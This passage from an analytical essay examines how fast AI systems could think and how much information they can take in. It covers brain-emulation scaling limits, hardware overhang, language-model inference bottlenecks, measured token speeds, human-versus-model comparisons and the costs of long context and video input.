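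Real simulations reach this limit quite early. In *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018), a simulation of 20,480 neurons stopped speeding up beyond 32 parallel processes, because the time the processes spent communicating and waiting for one another outweighed the gain from adding more. Larger networks could use more processes before this happened. As in CerebroSim, the spikes produce many small messages, which standard network equipment delivers slowly.

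The square-millimetre cortex model shows the same pattern. In *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021), it ran at about real time on ordinary processors, and communication took longer with more machines. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. The model required so little computation that keeping the data close together helped more than adding processors.

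The best speeds they list for this model on different hardware show how much the design of the machine matters:

| Hardware | Year | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, built for simulating neurons | 2019 | 1 |
| Two server processors | 2022 | 1.9 |
| One gaming GPU | 2023 | 3.7 |
| 35 boards of reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 |
| Four Graphcore AI chips | 2026 | 22.7 |

From 2019 to 2026, the figures rose about as fast as Bostrom's doubling every 18 months would predict. But the increase came mostly from changing the type of machine and the way it handles spikes, and there was little progress after 2023. Researchers hope to reach 100 times real time, which would let them simulate a day of learning in about 14 minutes.

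A whole human brain has about a million times as many neurons as this model. At the same number of synapses per chip, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill about 1.3 million Graphcore chips, and most signals between them would have to travel much farther. Cremonesi and Schürmann modelled the performance of three kinds of brain simulation and found that large ones were limited by how long messages took to arrive, never by how much data the network could carry. For the most detailed neurons, they predicted that the Intel processor they studied could not run in real time once its memory bandwidth was saturated. They left out long-term learning, which adds work.

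The speed of light constrains the largest claimed speedups. Schöfmann and colleagues' model exchanges spikes every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At 10,000 times real time, a machine would have 10 nanoseconds for each exchange, during which light travels 3 metres. At a million times real time, it would have 0.1 nanoseconds, during which light travels only 3 centimetres.

Engineers could relax this limit by putting neurons that are close together in the brain on neighbouring chips. Spikes between distant regions take longer to arrive in a real brain, so the simulation has more time to deliver them. If a spike takes 10 milliseconds in the brain, an emulation running at 10,000 times real time has a microsecond to deliver it, enough for light to travel 300 metres. An emulation filling a large building might reach that speed if its network added almost no delay. At a million times real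 time, the signal could travel at most 3 metres, so the machine would have to be about the size of a small room.

Running faster also takes more power. Schöfmann and colleagues' chips used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a synapse. If a brain has 10¹⁴ such events a second, a full emulation with the same efficiency would need 1.3 megawatts at normal speed and 13 gigawatts at 10,000 times normal speed. More efficient chips would reduce both numbers, but at any given efficiency, the power needed rises in proportion to the speed.

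Nobody has yet measured how fast an emulation of a whole human brain would run, because nobody has built one.

### One fast mind or many copies

The owners of a large computer could also use it to run many copies of an AI at ordinary speed. A machine with the throughput of 1,000 brains could in principle run one mind at 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 minds at human speed, or 50 minds at 20 times human speed. Communication delays rule out the fastest options first. For example, someone with eight Graphcore chips could run one square millimetre of cortex at 15.6 times real time, or two copies, on four chips each, at 22.7 times real time. Once a mind can't run any faster, extra hardware only helps to run more copies.

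A single fast mind would usually be better than several slower copies, if both were possible. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. Copies help most when they can divide up the work, and they lose time communicating. The notes conclude that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well. A group of people has more varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

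Science is an important case because much of the work is hard to divide. In the discussion below the notes, one commenter claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew, which would mean that the extra scientists added almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries, so later ones needed more effort for each advance. The commenters had little evidence to decide between the two explanations, and under either one it is hard to predict what a million extra AI researchers would achieve.

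Copies of an AI might work together better than people do. In the excerpt reprinted by AI Impacts, Bostrom suggests they could share a single goal and regularly exchange memories, so that each copy knew what the others had learned in the past hour. He does not expect the first brain emulations to exchange memories this way, because memories stored in one brain's wiring would not fit another's. Experiments and other slow steps in the outside world would still limit what extra thinking could achieve.

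### Hardware overhang

If the software for an early AI arrives several years after brain-equivalent computing, the hardware doublings will already have happened, so the AI might be fast or numerous from the start. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. If the software comes first, the earliest systems will be expensive to run and therefore rare.

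Vinge thought that writing the software for a mind would take many false starts, so machines with minds would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than brains.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined how the pace of change would depend on whether hardware or software is the main obstacle to human-level AI. They were responding to writers like Moravec, who expected cheap hardware to lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg summarized their argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the main obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The AI will take up nearly all of that computer, leaving little room for copies, and further growth will depend on how quickly people can build more hardware. If software is the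 main obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, run it at high speed, or run a larger version.

Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected AI to bring gradual change if it arrived early and sudden change if it arrived late. They found it hard to make a coherent case that AI would arrive late but bring gradual change. Sandberg thought software might well be the obstacle, since a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not improved AI as dramatically.

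Whether an overhang exists today depends on how much computing a human-level AI would need. If it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the $100 an hour that AI Impacts allows for a human worker would buy about 230 brain-equivalents at late-2025 chip prices, which is nearly eight doublings from one. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it would buy only about two, and at 10²¹ the hardware for one would cost over $400,000 an hour.

One objection is that the first capable systems will use all the hardware their developers can afford, however cheap it has become, because more computation gives better results. A company trying to be first might reach human-level performance only by having its AI reason at great length before each answer, which could cost more than hiring a person. Software and hardware would then improve together, without the long wait for missing ideas that Shulman and Sandberg's sudden scenario requires.

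This objection is strong for hardware used to run a system, but a company also needs hardware to train it, and that hardware becomes available when training ends. For example, after training a system, Colossus operating at 40% of its peak speed could run 80,000 copies if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 800 if each needed 10¹⁷. If each needed 10²¹, it could not run even one at full speed.

Programmers can often reduce the computing power a new program needs, so an AI that filled a whole data centre at first might soon leave room for copies. However, most chips are already in use, and their owners would have to give up that use or buy more chips. Spare hardware would also be easier to use for running extra copies than for speeding up one copy, because the copies could work separately.

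## How fast language models run, and what limits them

Language models are the most general AI systems whose speed we can measure today. They write text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. A model normally has to finish each token before starting the next, so the number of tokens it writes per second for one user is a good measure of its serial speed.

### How a model writes a token

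When a user sends a question, the model converts it into lists of numbers and passes them through its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by grids of weights, which are values the model learned in training. A layer can't start until it has the previous layer's output, and a large model may have about 100 layers. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, and the program uses the scores to pick one. It adds that token to the text, then sends the token through all the layers to get the next one.

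A language model can process all the tokens of a question together because it already has them. It has to generate its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. It stores intermediate results for the earlier text, so only the newest token has to go through the layers at each step.

For each new token, the processor has to fetch every weight the model uses from memory. With a single user, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition and then needs the next. The speed therefore can't exceed a simple ratio, as Erdil (2025) explains in *Inference Economics of Language Models*:

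**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights. If each is stored in two bytes, the processor reads 140 billion bytes per token. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so each token takes at least 42 milliseconds, and the model can write at most 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take only 0.14 milliseconds at the H100's peak speed.

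Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. K2 Horizon 375B A23B has 375 billion weights but uses 23 billion per token. Its maximum speed for one user is about 16 times what it would be if every token used all the weights.

### Delays between chips

An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so Llama 3 70B needs at least two of them anyway. With more chips, each reads a smaller share of the weights, and they all read at the same time. But the chips must also combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start, which happens about four times per layer. In Erdil's simplified model, passing a result from one chip to the next takes a microsecond, and each exchange involves roughly the square root of the total number of chips:

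**time per token = bytes read ÷ (chips × bandwidth per chip) + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)**

The table applies this to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. The first row is calculated as if the model fit on one chip, although it doesn't.

| H100s | Reading weights, milliseconds | Exchanging results, milliseconds | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
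| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 160 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, at 234 tokens a second. Adding more chips slows it down, as it did in the cortex simulations. For GPT-4, Erdil assumes a widely reported but unconfirmed design and gets a maximum of 56 tokens a second, on 173 chips.

Real services are slower than these maximums. In 2024 the fastest provider using ordinary GPUs ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second. The simplified model leaves out, for example, the fixed time needed to start an exchange. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a shorter web version of the paper, one common method takes 30 microseconds on a machine with eight H100s even to combine a single byte. Four such exchanges in each of 80 layers would take 9.6 milliseconds per token, so a fast service has to use quicker methods.

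Erdil also derives a rule of thumb for large models that use all their weights for every token. Their top speed falls with the square root of the number of weights and rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth. The square-root relationship fits measurements of Google's PaLM models fairly well. The 540-billion-weight model took 32 milliseconds per token and the 8-billion-weight model took 4, an eightfold difference for about 68 times as many weights.

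These limits weaken Bostrom's argument that an early AI would soon speed up on better hardware. Doubling a model's top speed through memory alone requires eight times the bandwidth. The bandwidth of Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs rose from about 0.7 trillion bytes a second in 2016 to about 8 trillion in 2024, doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate an eightfold gain takes about seven years, or about ten at the slower average rate for all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, whereas Bostrom expected speed to double every 18 months. Cutting the delays between chips to an eighth would help more, raising the top speed about fourfold.

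### Batches and guesses

After fetching a weight, a chip can use it for many users' requests, so providers process those requests together in a batch. On an H100 with two-byte weights, the arithmetic for about 300 users takes as long as fetching the weights once, so in the simplest case up to about 300 people can share a chip without slowing one another down.

Sharing a machine among many users greatly reduces the cost per token. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so the 26-chip machine in the table would cost $52 an hour. Serving one user at 234 tokens a second would cost about $62 per million tokens. If 300 users could share the machine, each at the same speed, the cost would fall to about 20 cents per million.

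In practice, bigger batches slow each user down, because the chips have more data to exchange and have to fetch each user's stored text separately. Bigger batches also greatly reduce the advantage of a mixture of experts, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses a random eighth of the experts, eight tokens will together need about 66% of them, and 32 tokens will need almost all of them.

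Providers therefore have to choose between low prices and high speed. *Inference Arithmetic* explains that customers who don't need an immediate answer can pay less, because the provider can collect their requests into larger batches. It also reports that real systems running a 70-billion-weight Llama model reach only 20–50% of their theoretical throughput.

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model because each pass can produce more than one token. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, just as it processes the words of a question together. The large model keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and replaces that one with its own choice, so the quality of the text stays the same. If it accepts one guess per pass on average, each pass produces an average of two tokens instead of one.

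Epoch AI says speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost. *The economics of speculative decoding* describes it as riskless for models that use all their weights, since the chip has to fetch those weights anyway and a wrong guess wastes only spare capacity. In a mixture-of-experts model, checking a wrong guess can require the chip to fetch experts it would not otherwise need.

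### Was 50 tokens a second a limit?

A year before his paper, Erdil had estimated a much lower speed by a different route. Writing on the forum LessWrong, Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected to comparing the clock rates of chips with the firing rates of neurons. Nvidia's A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second but needs about 4.5 microseconds to do even the smallest matrix multiplication (the operation that applies a grid of weights). A multiplication large enough to use most of the chip's power takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two such steps in each needs at least

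**200 steps × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token**

or 50 tokens a second. In that time, the A100 goes through 28 million clock cycles.

Erdil was right that clock rates are misleading, but his figure of 50 is a limit on efficient use, not on speed. If each step took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. Steps that short would leave most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, raising the cost per token.

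In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern argues that language models can run much faster. The essay starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-weight Llama model wrote 1,500 tokens a second on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each chip from almost an entire silicon wafer. According to Willison (2024), the chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so weights travel only a short distance. A 70-billion-weight model with two-byte weights still needs four of these chips.

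Gwern lists many ways to increase speed further, including shorter reasoning, tokens that each stand for more text, fewer layers, faster clocks, and chips with a particular model's weights built into the circuits. Gwern guesses that together they might cut the time to write a program from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. No one has combined all these methods, and some would probably make the model worse. But the demonstration alone shows that 50 tokens a second is not a general limit.

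A commenter on Erdil's post proposed an even more extreme machine, with a separate multiplier for every weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and the commenter thought it could run a million times faster than a brain. Someone replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, about one for each synapse, would cover some 2 square kilometres. Because light takes time to cross a kilometre, a single clock could tick at most 300,000 times a second, only 300 times the rate the commenter had assumed for the brain. The commenter answered that designers could use thousands of smaller chips with their own clocks, but signals would still take time to travel between them.

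### Measured speeds

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the speeds it measures. The table gives results from its *LLM Leaderboard* on 30 October 2026. The score combines ten tests of ability, and the cost is the average for one task in those tests. The effort setting, in brackets, controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per second | Seconds before the answer starts |
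|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | $7.76 | 83 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 | 97 | 644 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 | 80 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 | 79 | 237 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | $1.42 | 58 | 2.0 |
| K2 Horizon 375B A23B | 18 | under $0.01 | 681 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12 | $0.69 | 439 | 6.9 |
| Celeris-1 | – | – | 1,663 | 0.5 |

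The most capable models still write at roughly the speed Erdil calculated in early 2024, and they are no faster than older models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, ran at 148 tokens a second in the same measurements. Companies seem to have used most of the improvement in hardware to run better models and serve more people rather than to make each model faster.

A model's speed can also change after release. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* listed GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second at maximum effort in September and 79 in late October. Changes in demand or in the provider's batch size could cause this, so small differences in speed between models are weak evidence about the hardware.

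Several companies now sell extra speed. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* describes as 2.5 times faster. Willison (2026) reports that it cost six times the normal price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a similar mode for GPT-5.6 Sol. The biggest gains come from specialised chips. Also in February, Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras* reported that a smaller version of OpenAI's coding model ran at more than 1,000 tokens a second. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that Cerebras hardware could run the full GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second.

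| Service | Date | Claimed speed | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | February 2026 | – | $5 / $25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | February 2026 | 2.5 times standard | $30 / $150 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | over 1,000 tokens a second | not announced at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | August 2026 | about 54 tokens a second (implied) | $4 / $20 |
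| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode | August 2026 | up to 2.5 times standard | above standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 tokens a second | not announced at launch |

The standard price of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and its standard speed is implied by OpenAI's claim that Ultrafast is up to 14 times as fast. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that both Ultrafast figures are maximums and that OpenAI did not explain how often customers would get them. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) promises no loss of quality, but this claim, like OpenAI's, comes from a seller.

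If the claims hold up, moving a leading model to different hardware immediately made it 14 times faster. At Bostrom's rate of one doubling every 18 months, that speedup would have taken almost six years. So an early AI could become much faster soon after its release, but mainly because someone redesigned its hardware, and they can't keep doing that at the same rate.

### Comparing models with people

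People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second, and a fast typist writes about one word a second. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces about 60 words a second, which is about 24 times as fast as speech and 60 times as fast as typing.

Neither comparison measures thought, because the words a person says or types leave out most of the thinking that produced them. A chess player can consider several moves before naming one, and a mathematician may spend a month on an idea that fits in a sentence.

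One calculation from an online forum shows how much depends on this. It starts with a model that writes 240 tokens a second, or 180 words, and assumes that a person thinks at one word a second. The model also never rests, while a person does perhaps six hours of intensive work a day, five days a week. That is 30 hours out of 168, so working nonstop gives the model another factor of 5.6:

**180 × 5.6 ≈ 1,000 times as fast as a person**

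The arithmetic is fine, but one word a second is the speed of typing. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Assumed speed of human thought | Model's advantage while both work | Advantage over a whole week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word a second (fast typing) | 180 | about 1,000 |
| 2.5 words a second (speech) | 72 | about 400 |
| 20 words a second | 9 | about 50 |
| 180 words a second | 1 | 5.6 |

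Nobody knows which row is right, or whether the speed of thought can be measured in words at all. The factor of 5.6 is more reliable, but it comes from working longer hours rather than thinking faster.

Erdil prefers to compare computing power, which gives the opposite answer. He assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a leading model of early 2024 needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token. A computer as powerful as a brain could run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, the model does only 1/200 to 1/20 as much computing as a brain, so Erdil concludes that such models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

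This comparison depends on uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the model would do about 0.5 to 5 times as much computing as a brain. The comparison also assumes that more computation means more thinking, although a better algorithm could do the same thinking with less computation. One commenter objected to comparing a chip's FLOP/s, which describes the results it can deliver, with a figure for what might be going on inside the brain.

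Erdil's stronger point is that speed means little without quality. Engineers can make a model generate text faster by giving it fewer layers, but its answers get worse. GPT-4 generated text more slowly than GPT-3.5, yet Erdil would say GPT-4 thinks faster on a hard problem.

Another commenter suggested comparing how long people and models take on the hardest tasks that both can do, and guessed that models were 10 to 100 times faster. This seems the most sensible definition of thinking speed, because it includes all the time spent on a task. It also leaves a model's thinking speed undefined for tasks the model can't do.

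### Time to finish a task

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to answer, because it may reason at length first. In Artificial Analysis' measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 took 644 seconds to start its answer at maximum effort. If it reasoned at its normal writing speed throughout, it wrote about 62,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. A 500-token answer took 649 seconds in total, or 0.8 tokens a second, which is slower than a fast typist. At low effort, the same model finished in 11 seconds, but its test score fell from 58 to 35.

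We can't tell from the token count alone whether those 62,000 tokens accomplish as much as a single human insight or a week of reading and checking. AI agents face further delays because each step has to wait for the one before, and the agent may also have to wait for a program to run or a web page to load.

Chess computers were once capable but slow. Erdil says that in 1997 a home computer could play as well as the best humans only if it had far more time than they had. Another commenter disputed this, because strong players also improve with extra time and search more selectively than 1990s programs did. Both could be right, depending on whether the human also gets extra time. The first AI to match people at some kind of research might likewise be slower than they are.

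METR's time horizons are expressed in a skilled person's working time, so they don't measure how fast a model works. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task of that length in 20 minutes or two days. METR's study of programmers, which found little speed-up from AI, doesn't measure a model's speed either, because it timed people working with AI tools.

In RE-Bench (2024), METR gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research problems and the same time limits. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32 hours. Newer models can handle much longer tasks than the 2024 models METR tested, so people may now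 need more than eight hours to catch up.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks take an expert several hours. Leading models finished them roughly 100 times faster than the experts. That figure counts only the time the model was running, and the experts' work was still better on average. When OpenAI added the time for a person to check the result and redo the work if it wasn't good enough, the speed advantage shrank to less than twofold.

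## How much information an AI can take in

Some early forecasters expected better hardware to let an AI take in more information as well as think faster. Taking in more information can mean having access to more sources, processing information at a higher rate, or using more of it at once, and a machine can do one without the others. A security program connected to 1,000 cameras has access to more sources than any guard. But if it can process only ten pictures a second, it checks each camera less than once a minute. And if it examines each picture separately, it won't detect that the same person has walked past two cameras.

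In 1998 Bostrom wanted to give a neural network cameras, microphones and touch sensors so that it could learn as a child does, not so that it could outdo human senses. In the 2014 excerpt that AI Impacts reprints, he goes further and suggests adding millions of sensors and a larger working memory, since people can hold only four or five items in mind at once. A mind that could hold more might intuitively grasp complex relationships that people have to work out step by step.

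### What people take in and what they use

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that about 10⁹ bits a second reach a person's senses, while behaviour uses only about 10. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The first number comes from the eye. A cone, one of the cells that detect coloured light, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and one eye has about 6 million of them:

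**270 × 6,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second**

For the second number, Zheng and Meister work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at 10 bits a second. Other activities give similar results:

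| Activity | Basis | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing random binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28 to 45 |
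| Speaking, in 17 languages | Recorded speech | 39 |

The cube and card figures cover only the time the person spent looking, which suggests that slow fingers are not the main limit. The rates in the table differ by a factor of eight or more, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The figure for the senses measures the capacity of the cells, whereas the figure for behaviour includes only differences that matter to a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The eye also compresses its signal before sending it to the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million. Using those figures reduces the gap between intake and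 behaviour from a factor of 100 million to a factor of between 1 million and 10 million.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the low figure leaves out unconscious control of the body. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. So 10 to 50 bits a second is probably a reasonable figure for comparing people with a language model, but it is too low for comparing them with a robot.

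Another objection is that people absorb far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister reply by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens had learned that edges fell within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 degrees, which is only about two bits of information. The experiment shows that a visible change in the brain can involve very little information, but it is one example, and nobody has measured everything a child learns by looking.

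The disagreement matters for AI because it changes estimates of how much data a human upbringing contains. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. If the child is awake for 12 hours a day and keeps only 10 bits a second, the total is about 80 megabytes. LeCun's figure is more than ten million times larger, and the amount that shapes a child's mind could lie anywhere between the two.

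### Why models read faster than they write

A language model can process all the tokens in a document together, so the processor fetches each weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of them. Reading speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the processor does arithmetic, whereas memory bandwidth limits writing speed.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a model with 7 billion weights on an Nvidia A100. The chip can fetch the weights about 145 times a second, which limits it to writing about 145 tokens a second for one user. Reading takes about 14 billion FLOP per token, so the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s is enough to read about 22,000 tokens a second.

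*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 250 words a minute, a person would take 400 minutes to read a 100,000-word book. The book comes to about 133,000 tokens, so a model that read 10,000 tokens a second would finish it in about 13 seconds.

That model speed is an assumption. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, processed 128 input tokens in 37 to 86 milliseconds on one desktop machine, depending on the number format, or about 1,500 to 3,500 tokens a second.

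| Reader | Tokens per second | Time for the book |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 250 words a minute | 5.6 | 400 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B on a desktop machine, from the measured rate | 1,500 to 3,500 | 38 to 90 seconds |
| Assumed model | 10,000 | 13 seconds |
| 7-billion-weight model on an A100, at peak speed | 22,000 | 6 seconds |

At the measured rate, the model reads about 270 to 620 times as fast as the person. This is only a rough guide to how fast it would read a whole book. The test used just 128 tokens, so fetching the weights probably took up much of the time, and the machine might process longer passages more efficiently. But each token also takes more work as the text before it grows. The leading models of 2026 are much larger and run on much faster hardware.

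In the same tests, splitting the model's layers between two machines, so that they worked like an assembly line, less than doubled the reading speed. The two machines took 76–84% as long as one machine to read a text of 4,096 tokens, and 63–69% as long for 8,192 tokens. Splitting every layer across both machines also sped up long texts, but for a text of 128 tokens, the machines would need about 41 milliseconds to exchange results, roughly as long as one machine could take to read the whole text.

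These speeds measure how fast a model processes text, but not how well it understands it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) timed models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, made by repeating the string "10" until the input was long enough. A person who skims also covers more words and understands less, so a fair comparison would test both the model and the person on the book afterwards.

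### The cost of a long input

A model's context window is the amount of input it can consider at once. A step called attention compares each token in the window with the earlier ones to find what is relevant. In the standard design, a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, which *FBS* (2026) calls the quadratic cost of attention.

For each new token, the work is roughly

**FLOP for attention ≈ 4 × layers × numbers representing each token × earlier tokens**

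A model built like Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, so when it processes a new token, attending to each earlier token takes about 2.6 million FLOP. Passing the new token through the weights takes 140 billion FLOP, regardless of the text's length. Attention therefore takes more computation than the weights after about 53,000 tokens, less than halfway through the book.

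In this design, the model also has to store about a third of a megabyte of intermediate results for each token. The table shows both requirements on hardware that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the peak speed of one H100, although the model and its stored results would need the memory of several H100s.

| Input | Time for weights | Time for attention | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 3 gigabytes |
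| The book, 133,000 tokens | 19 seconds | 23 seconds | 44 gigabytes |
| 1 million tokens | 140 seconds | 22 minutes | 330 gigabytes |

A million tokens is 7.5 times as long as the book but takes the model about 35 times as long to read. A longer context also slows the model's writing, because the processor has to fetch the stored results along with the weights for each new token. On a given amount of memory bandwidth, the model's top writing speed falls by about a quarter with the book in its context window and by about 70% with a million tokens.

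Newer designs reduce memory and computation by storing less per token or by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, at the risk of missing something relevant. Long inputs still take a lot of hardware. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses eight H100s for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen for the larger GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 to hold the models and their stored results at the longest inputs it tests.

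A provider can avoid some of the work by keeping the stored results between requests. The model then has to process only the new text, though it still compares that text with everything before it. An AI agent's input may consist of a long history that barely changes from one step to the next, followed by a short new message such as the output of a program. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) tests this pattern with an input of 131,000 tokens, of which only 144 are new.

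### How much of the input a model can use

Context windows in 2026 are large enough for whole books. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* uses inputs of up to a million tokens in its tests. That is about 750,000 words, or seven and a half books of 100,000 words each. For the model Qwen3-32B, the paper extends the window with a method called YaRN and uses inputs of up to 262,000 tokens.

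A person can't hold even one book in mind word for word, so this looks like the larger working memory that Bostrom described. But a context window only determines how much text the model can accept, and the model may still overlook a sentence or find two relevant passages without connecting them.

*Token Arena* (2026) measures "effective context", the longest input at which a model keeps at least 90% accuracy on RULER and AA-LCR, two tests of finding and reasoning about information. Many services fall below 90% well before their advertised maximum, so a window of a million tokens is weak evidence that a model can work reliably with that much input.

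Even 90% accuracy can be too low for a task that depends on many details. Suppose an AI has to combine ten facts from different parts of a long contract and has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. It could do better by finding and checking each fact separately, but then it would be working through the contract piece by piece, much as a person does.

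People remember parts of a book for years after reading it, but a model normally loses the contents of its context window when the session ends, unless a program saves them as notes or the developer later uses them for training. So during a task an AI may have exact access to far more text than a person would, yet remember less of it afterwards.

### Live sound and video

Sound and pictures contain far more data than text. A stream of high-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times. CD-quality sound delivers 705,600 bits a second to one ear, according to figures collected by Xie and Alanwar, and telephone systems can keep speech intelligible with under 24,000. The words in speech carry only about 39 bits a second. A transcript of a conversation therefore takes far less data than a recording, but it omits the speaker's tone of voice.

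A language model has to convert video into tokens before using it. If each frame takes 250 tokens, a context window of a million tokens fills up in 67 minutes at one frame a second, and in less than seven minutes at ten frames a second. Ten frames a second is 2,500 tokens a second, which is within the range that even the desktop machine managed for text, so reading speed may be a smaller problem than the size of the window. A system that watches all day has to discard or summarize most of what it sees, as people do.

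A model can process recorded video as fast as its hardware allows. A live camera supplies only one second of events each second, so no AI can take in its footage faster than that. A faster AI can instead watch more cameras at once or do more computation on each frame.

For live input, an AI also has to respond quickly. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by someone at the robot maker 1X, estimates that voice assistants in 2025 took 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to respond after the user stopped speaking. It also estimates that people in conversation react five to ten times a second, and make about ten decisions a second about where to look and where to put their hands and feet. These figures are rough, and 1X has a commercial interest in faster-reacting machines, but *Human-Less LLM Serving* also gives a target of under 200 milliseconds for voice services. Large batches lower costs and long reasoning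 improves answers, but both make that target harder to meet.

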